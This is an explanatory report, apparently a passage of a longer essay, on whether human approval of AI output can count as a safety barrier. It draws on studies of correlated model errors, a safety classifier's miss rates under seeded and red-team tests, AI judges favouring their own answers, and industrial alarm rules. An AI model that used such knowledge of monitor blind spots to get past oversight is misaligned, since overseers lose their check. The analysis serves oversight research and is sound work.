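Of the two mixed pairs, only the one with the stronger reviewer improved the code, so using a different developer's model is not enough to make a good reviewer. In the other pair, GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's ten failures but broke 13 programs that had worked, so a person who received only the final version would have started from worse code than the original. These were contest problems with precise specifications, and reviewers that could run the code would probably break less of it.

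### Why two checks seldom multiply

Two barriers multiply each other's protection only if they fail independently. The general rule is:

*chance that both fail = chance that the AI fails × chance that the person fails on an error the AI missed*

Suppose an AI reviewer and a human reviewer each catch 90% of errors. If the person also catches 90% of the errors the AI misses, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of errors, a risk reduction factor of 100. If the AI mostly misses subtle errors and the person catches only half of those it misses, both miss 5% and the factor is 20. If the person catches none of the errors the AI misses, the factor is 10, the same as for the AI alone. The person's overall catch rate is 90% in all three cases, so measuring each check separately cannot distinguish them.

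Two checks can have a common-cause failure without influencing each other, because an ambiguous specification, a difficult case or the same textbook can mislead both. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers at two universities independently wrote the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

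Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 agent-written programs on a million inputs and found 429 on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many agents had made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes different.

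Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues let every possible trio of programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which accounted for more than half of the individual failures. No trio failed on more than 419 inputs, and the average implies that almost every trio that failed at all failed on about that many. Voting therefore removed the unusual mistakes but not the ones that programs shared. The experiment used only one specification, and a clearer one might have produced fewer shared mistakes.

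### How often models make the same mistakes

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered more ground, with twelve models and 224 problems. They compared the failures that two programs shared with the number expected by chance:

*expected shared failures = failures of program 1 × failures of program 2 ÷ number of tests*

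If one program fails 10 of 40 tests and another fails 8, they would share 2 failures on average by chance. About two-thirds of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. The overlap was larger for edge cases, such as the biggest permitted input, which worries safety engineers because accidents often begin in unusual conditions. Letting five programs vote raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if their failures were independent. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

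Multiple-choice tests show whether models also give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. If this continues, AI reviewers will become less independent of the systems they check while people rely on them more, because errors will be harder to see.

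Consulting more models is therefore a poor remedy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting did not reliably identify the correct answer.

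Random guessing is a low standard of comparison, since people are also drawn to attractive wrong options. Forecasting research allows a fairer comparison with people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, whereas earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This suggests that a second person may add more than a second model, but it does not show how far a person's errors overlap with a model's.

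All these studies measure models that do the same task, whereas a reviewer looks for mistakes in finished work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewing directly by planting 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 57%. That is a useful gain, but two reviews by the strongest outside model found nearly as many, so that model's skill may have mattered more than its independence. The evidence is weak because Song worked alone and had to discard one set of records of uncertain origin.

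### Do models favour their own work?

A model used to mark other models' answers overrates those that share its errors. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others and found that this inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the marker. If both models give the same wrong answer, it is counted as right.

Some models also prefer their own writing for reasons unrelated to shared mistakes. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), several models ranked medical answers, including their own, and each ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so an organisation cannot solve the problem this way.

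The bias varies between models, however. In *UDA* (2025), some models underrated their own answers by as much as 38% on one set of questions, while others overrated theirs by up to 90%. An organisation would have to measure the bias of the model it uses as a reviewer. A person relying on that reviewer cannot see the bias in an individual verdict.

### The overlap between testers and classifier

Few studies measure whether a person catches the errors that an AI check misses. Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers comes closest, because the company also ran its classifier on the same planted commands. Anthropic reported that testers refused 143 commands and the classifier blocked 937. The classifier blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier had allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

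| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier, the testers or both stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, and 110 got past both. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. They caught 13.6% of all commands, so they would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's.

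*classifier alone: 1,053 ÷ 116 = 9.1*

*classifier and tester, observed: 1,053 ÷ 110 = 9.6*

*classifier and tester, if independent: about 10.5*

The tester raised the risk reduction factor by only 0.5, mainly because the testers caught little. Even full independence would have raised it by only 1.4. With a more careful reviewer, dependence would remove more protection.

These figures are calculated from one study by Anthropic, which sells the classifier, and they depend on a cell with six cases. With so few cases, such testers could plausibly catch anywhere from 2% to 11% of the classifier's misses. Chance alone probably does not explain the gap from 13.6%, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Its cause cannot be determined from the counts. Some commands may have looked harmless to everybody, but Anthropic has not published them.

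The testers also saw ordinary permission prompts without the classifier's verdict, so the table describes two separate checks in sequence. People may behave differently when they know that an AI has already approved something.

### The person beside the AI reviewer

An AI reviewer may let the human reviewer focus on design. Newman and colleagues found that interviewees were less worried about reviewing at this level if they could trust the AI to remove many defects. AI review may also make objecting easier, which is relevant to the critics' premise that refusing is difficult. Reviewers noticed that authors took comments less personally, and one said they could tell an author that "it's the AI that's complaining about your code".

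Reviewers already need some of that attention for design problems that colleagues used to settle before the code was submitted. In a survey of developers, 56% agreed and 15% disagreed that authors now discuss a change's design less before submitting it.

There is also experimental evidence that a person and an AI critic complement each other. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues, in which trained critic models caught more bugs than unaided people but also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with a critic reported fewer of these invented bugs than the critic did alone. Here the person helped by sorting true objections from false ones. But this sorting covers only what the AI has flagged, which leaves open who looks for problems the AI did not mention.

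*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila et al., 2025) reports randomised trials at Meta of an AI tool that wrote a repair for each problem a reviewer had pointed out. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw the repairs, because they felt responsible for checking them too. The slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the repairs to authors but collapsed them for reviewers. This suggests the reviewers were checking the AI's work, at least in a trial that lasted five weeks in late 2024. In an industrial study the paper cites, pull requests also took longer to close, although developers resolved 73.8% of the automated comments.

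The evidence that people treat an AI review as a sign that a change has already been checked is less direct. The Microsoft developers' worry about relying too much on AI review is only an impression. Bodkin and colleagues found that, among high-volume accounts, people commented on particular lines in only 3–7% of pull requests, but they did not record whether an AI had reviewed those changes first. The radiologists who usually gave wrong ratings after receiving wrong suggestions are a closer comparison, because an AI review that reports no problems in a faulty change is also wrong advice.

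The harm this signal does depends on how good the human check was before. Suppose 40 serious errors arrive each week and an AI reviewer catches half, leaving 20 for the person.

| Reviewer | Errors let through without AI | With AI, same care as before | With AI, less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried, catches 30% | 28 | 14 | 20, if the person stops reading |
| Careful, catches 90% | 4 | 2 | 14, if the catch rate falls to 30% |

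Adding an AI reviewer helps a team whose reviewers were already skimming, even if they then stop checking altogether, but a team with careful reviewers can end up letting through more than three times as many errors as before. The table also assumes that people are as good at finding the errors the AI misses as other errors, but the overlap among Anthropic's testers gives some reason to doubt this.

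It is unknown which column describes real teams. *Who Pays the Review Cost* lists automation bias and fatigue among reviewers of AI-written code as subjects that still need controlled and field studies. It also raises the question of whether AI review of AI output provides independent assurance or only moves the uncertainty to the person who approves it.

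## When a safety case may count human confirmation as a barrier

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a plant or system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Saying that an engineer approves every output adds little to that argument without evidence of how often the engineer stops a dangerous one. Process safety engineers faced this problem long before language models, because many chemical plants depend on an operator to close a valve when an alarm sounds. They have rules for when that operator counts as a barrier and how much risk reduction to credit.

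### The rules for an operator who answers an alarm

Many of the rules belong to a method called layers of protection analysis (LOPA). An analyst estimates how often something starts to go wrong and multiplies this by the probability of failure on demand of each barrier. Suppose a tank's filling control fails once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and an automatic valve fails once in 100 demands:

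*0.1 a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 overflows a year, or one in 10,000 years*

Because the multiplication assumes independent failures, the rules are strict about independence. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) describes how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, judges such claims. A barrier must be independent of the cause and of the other barriers. It must also be effective, which for a person means detecting the problem, deciding what to do and doing it. The plant must have documents to prove both independence and effectiveness. Plants often claim credit after considering only detection. HSE would refuse credit if the operator relied on the control system's own sensor, used a valve that belonged to another barrier, or had other demands on their time.

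In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, the safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) set conditions for counting a human response as an independent protection layer (IPL). The operator's time limit should be at most half the time the process takes to become dangerous, and more than five minutes even in a control room. Each response needs a written guide, training for everyone who might be on shift, regular drills and an audit. They don't count a correction by the person whose own mistake started the event, because whatever caused the mistake, such as fatigue or a wrong instruction, may still be present. They also don't count a response that requires someone to diagnose a novel fault.

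An operator who meets such conditions is usually assigned a probability of failure on demand of 0.1. HSE gives this as the typical figure for a well-designed system. It says a plant may achieve 0.01 at best, and only if it takes exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training, and monitors the results. Bridges and colleagues cap the credit at 0.1 and allow none if the probability is higher.

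Claiming more than a factor of 10 also changes the legal and engineering status of the operator. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm with an operator's response becomes a safety instrumented system above that factor, and the much more demanding standard BS EN 61511 applies. EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, makes clear that the figure covers the whole function, so a perfect alarm cannot compensate for an inattentive operator. HSE lists the conditions for such alarms, following EEMUA's guidance:

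- The alarm is independent of the process control system.
- The written response is "simple, obvious and invariant", and the operator has trained in it.
- The alarm looks different from all others, has the highest priority and stays on view while it is active.
- The plant states the operator's workload and performance and verifies them.

Regulators may also decide that people should not be the last barrier. In 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot overflowed and its vapour exploded. Until then, operators at such sites both controlled the filling of tanks and provided the risk reduction. Chambers notes that an electromechanical final barrier came afterwards.

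### How an approver of AI output compares

An approver can meet some of these conditions more easily than a plant operator can. An unapproved output usually has no effect, so the approver can take an extra day or ask a colleague. Organisations can also train approvers and keep records to the same standard as any plant.

The alarm condition fails most clearly, because nothing marks an output as dangerous. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that every alarm should be useful and relevant to the operator and have a defined response. A permission prompt for a harmless command would fail this test, and users approve 97% of the prompts in Claude Code. A process engineer would call most of these prompts nuisance alarms and remove them.

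The rule against novel diagnosis is a more serious obstacle for general-purpose AI. Refusing an output is simple, but deciding when to refuse may require the approver to work out what is wrong with an analysis nobody has seen before. Training cannot make this response invariant. An organisation could restrict the approver to one kind of output with a known list of dangerous errors, but confirmation would then no longer cover everything the AI can produce.

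Reviewers can run short of time as the number of outputs grows. Bridges and colleagues cite older estimates that a worker in a nuclear control room has a 90% chance of making the right diagnosis within ten minutes and a 99% chance within 40. These figures don't transfer directly to documents or code, but the reviewer in the earlier example has only 72 seconds for each output.

Independence often fails without anyone noticing. If the engineer who approves a calculation also wrote the request for it and gave the wrong pressure, the engineer helped cause the error. An engineer who reads the AI's explanation before checking the calculation may repeat the AI's mistake. ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator, tells inspectors to look for operators who rely so much on automatic protection that they no longer do their own part reliably. An approver who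 sees a favourable AI review may likewise rely on it and check less carefully.

Bridges and colleagues also offer a formula, adapted from a method of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that shows how much working conditions matter:

*failure probability = 0.0008 × multipliers for poor conditions × practice factor*

The multiplier is 10 for barely adequate time and 5 for a boring task that needs full attention for more than 45 minutes. The practice factor is roughly (250 ÷ practices per year)^0.6, where a practice is a drill or a real occurrence of the same alarm. For an approver who faces both conditions and sees a particular kind of dangerous output once a year, the calculated probability of failure is above 1, so failure is practically certain. With monthly practice it is about 0.25, and with weekly practice about 0.105, which is still slightly too high to earn credit. These numbers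 are only an illustration, because the formula was made for alarms and has a further term for very frequent practice. They suggest that an approver who almost never sees a dangerous output needs to be shown artificial ones.

### Measured catch rates beside a factor of 10

The table converts the results of Anthropic's seeded test into risk reduction factors and sets them beside HSE's figures for operators.

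| Check | Dangerous items stopped | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.05 |
| Paid testers, all sessions | 13.6% | 1.16 |
| Auto mode's classifier | 89% | 9.1 |
| Classifier and testers together | 89.6% | 9.6 |
| Operator in a well-designed system (HSE, typical) | 90% | 10 |
| Operator after exceptional care (HSE, best) | 99% | 100 |

The testers would have to miss only about an eighth or a ninth as many commands to reach the credit that a trained operator normally gets. The combination comes close to 10 only because of the classifier. A safety case that claimed 9.6 for "human oversight" would credit the person with the software's contribution. The software would need its own justification, and TR 5469 offers no accepted method for that if the model is in Class III.

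A plant's safety case should not copy any of Anthropic's figures. Chambers ranks data sources from performance at the same site on the same process down to published data without support, and Anthropic's test ranks near the bottom for a plant. A maintenance engineer who knows the pump may do far better than the testers.

The test is also limited because each tester met only one planted command, so the result is an average over people. It would be the same if one tester in seven always caught such commands and the others never did, or if every tester had a one-in-seven chance of catching one. In the first case, a plant could find the careful people and give them the job, but in the second it would have to change the task.

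The kind of danger matters just as much. The classifier missed 11% of the planted commands but 17% of the real actions in Anthropic's earlier evaluation. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it by inserting synthetic dangers into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The miss rates of 11%, 17% and 7% give factors of 9.1, 5.9 and 14.3. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. The classifier also changed between tests, so a safety case that relied on any of these figures would need new tests after every update.

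### What could earn the credit

Seeded tests are the most direct evidence if they run unannounced during ordinary work and at the ordinary volume. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills on 12 alarms at three companies, in which every operator responded correctly and in time. But the supervisor handed the operator a card that described the alarm, so the drills did not measure whether operators would notice it. Showing an approver a dangerous output and asking what to do would probably give equally good results, but it would not test whether the approver notices the danger, the step at which approvers fail.

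The number of tests also matters. Each alarm had between five and 12 drills. Five successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The 98 successes together rule out a rate above about 3%, but only if it is fair to pool the alarms and the operators. Bridges and colleagues would double the drill failure rate to allow for the stress of a real event, and 6% would still pass. The same arithmetic shows how many seeded errors a plant needs before it can claim a miss rate below 10%:

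| Seeded errors missed | Seeded errors needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |

To claim a factor of 100, the reviewers would have to catch 299 out of 299.

Because of the prevalence effect, a reviewer who sees a planted error every week will probably catch more real errors too. That is good for safety, but the measured detection rate then holds only while the seeding continues. Tests should also include sound items that look suspicious, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error without being useful as a check.

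Other records are easier to collect but are weaker evidence. HSE asks plants to monitor how often alarms sound, how quickly operators respond, how many alarms are a nuisance and how heavy the workload is. For approvals, the equivalents are items per reviewer, time per decision and refusal rates. A decision time of 1.2 seconds, as at Cigna, is enough to refuse credit without any test, but 20 minutes is not enough to grant it, since the reviewer may have spent them on the wrong page. A sudden fall in refusals warrants a closer look, though the AI may only have improved. The claim holds only with a cap on items per reviewer, because a catch rate measured at ten items a day is weak evidence of the rate at a hundred.

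Seeded tests cover only errors that somebody thought to plant. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026 test whether the responsible people understand the work they accepted. Independent auditors choose a piece of AI research and call in the people accountable for it at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, these people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer. The auditors grade their understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A failure stops the release of anything that depends on the work until the team has remedied the failure.

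If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits for leading AI companies, and nobody has piloted them. Bodkin and colleagues expect people to check more carefully when they know that an audit may come, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable showed less automation bias. But an audit doesn't measure what share of errors people catch. An engineer may understand a procedure and still overlook a wrong digit in it, so a safety case would need both audit results and a measured catch rate.

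### An engineer who approves maintenance procedures

Suppose the pump plant uses a language model to draft maintenance procedures, and an engineer must approve each one before mechanics use it. One draft covers replacing the seal on a solvent pump. The mechanic has to close and lock the valves on both sides, drain the casing and check that no pressure remains before undoing the bolts. For one of those valves, the draft gives the number of a valve on the neighbouring pump, so a mechanic who follows it may open a casing that is still connected to a pressurised line.

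The example has a clear hazardous event and usually a safe state, since rejecting a draft leaves the old procedure in force. But the plant cannot simply adopt the figure of 0.1, because HSE's guidance on operator response excludes the reliability of people who do design, maintenance and testing work. ONR, however, expects a nuclear safety case to consider engineers and analysts who do not work directly on the plant. It calls maintenance mistakes latent errors because they cause harm only when the equipment is later needed. An approval error can also stay hidden until a mechanic uses the procedure on the pump.

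To make the check independent, an engineer who did not write the request to the model approves each draft. The engineer compares the valve numbers in the draft with the tags on the pump, because the model may have worked from an outdated drawing. Each check takes 90 minutes, including the walk to the pump, so 500 drafts a year take 750 hours. The plant therefore divides the work between two engineers and allows each two approvals a day.

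Suppose 2% of the drafts contain a dangerous error, which comes to ten a year, and that six of these leave out a step and four name a wrong valve. Over the year, the plant mixes 60 altered drafts in with the real ones, 40 with a missing step and 20 with a wrong valve number. The engineers catch all 40 missing steps but only 5 of the wrong valve numbers, perhaps because they have started to skip the walk. Their overall catch rate is 75%, which would reduce dangerous errors by a factor of 4, but this average is misleading because the two rates are so different. The 40 successes support a miss rate below 10% for missing steps, so the plant can claim a factor of 10 there. For wrong valve numbers the factor is only 1.3, and a cautious safety case would include no reduction for them.

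*dangerous procedures reaching mechanics in the safety case = 6 × 0.1 + 4 = 4.6 a year*

The factor of 10 for missing steps still leaves 0.6 errors a year, because these errors occur much more often than the rare events for which plants usually credit an operator. The plant could send the engineers back to the pumps and test again. It could also fit a captive key, a lock that releases the key to the pump casing only when the right valve is closed. Bridges and colleagues give this device a failure probability of 0.01 and a cost of $500 to $1,000. If it worked as well here, it would cut the four wrong-valve errors a year to 0.04, which the engineers could match only by catching 99% of them. A key doesn't help when a draft omits the test for solvent vapour in the air, so the approval still has a purpose.

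The mechanic's pressure check could be another barrier if a site rule requires it for every job. If the check appears only in the AI's draft, the same error that puts the wrong valve in the draft may also remove the check.

### Article 14 and other requirements

*Article 14* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires designers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under its fourth paragraph, which the *EU AI Act Implementation Guide* reproduces, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when a system provides information or recommendations for people's decisions.

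Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, because the bias persisted after training in the research that Green cites. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, adds that the law focuses on AI providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the pump example, the provider could use the manual to warn the engineers about over-reliance, but the plant decides whether they have 90 minutes or 72 seconds.

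The obligation has not started yet. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already fall under the EU product laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

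An Annex III system that is on the market before the first date is covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unmodified. The new law also narrowed the definition of "safety component", a category that can make a system high-risk. The definition now excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance, but still includes AI whose failure would endanger people. A language model that drafts procedures for a chemical plant would probably fall outside Article 14, unless its provider intended it for a safety function.

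The amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I to which fewer of the Act's duties apply. Requirements for AI in machinery will instead come through delegated acts, detailed rules that the European Commission adopts, which must apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Bodkin and colleagues looked for rules on human understanding and found a similar gap elsewhere. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard for managing AI, auditors check that management processes exist, but the standard does not address what staff understand. In 2026, US bank regulators revised their guidance on managing model risk but excluded generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are novel and changing quickly.

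The existing requirements closest to a measured catch rate are older and concern alarms and reactors. HSE requires a plant to state and verify an operator's performance if it claims that the operator reduces risk by a factor of more than 10. ONR expects evidence that a claimed human action is feasible and reliable, with more realistic trials for actions that are new, complex or important. It also warns against relying on operating records alone, because people under-report failures. According to Bridges and colleagues, US nuclear plants must test every operator once a year on abnormal procedures. A regulator could require the same of people who approve AI output, using deliberately planted errors instead of simulated faults.
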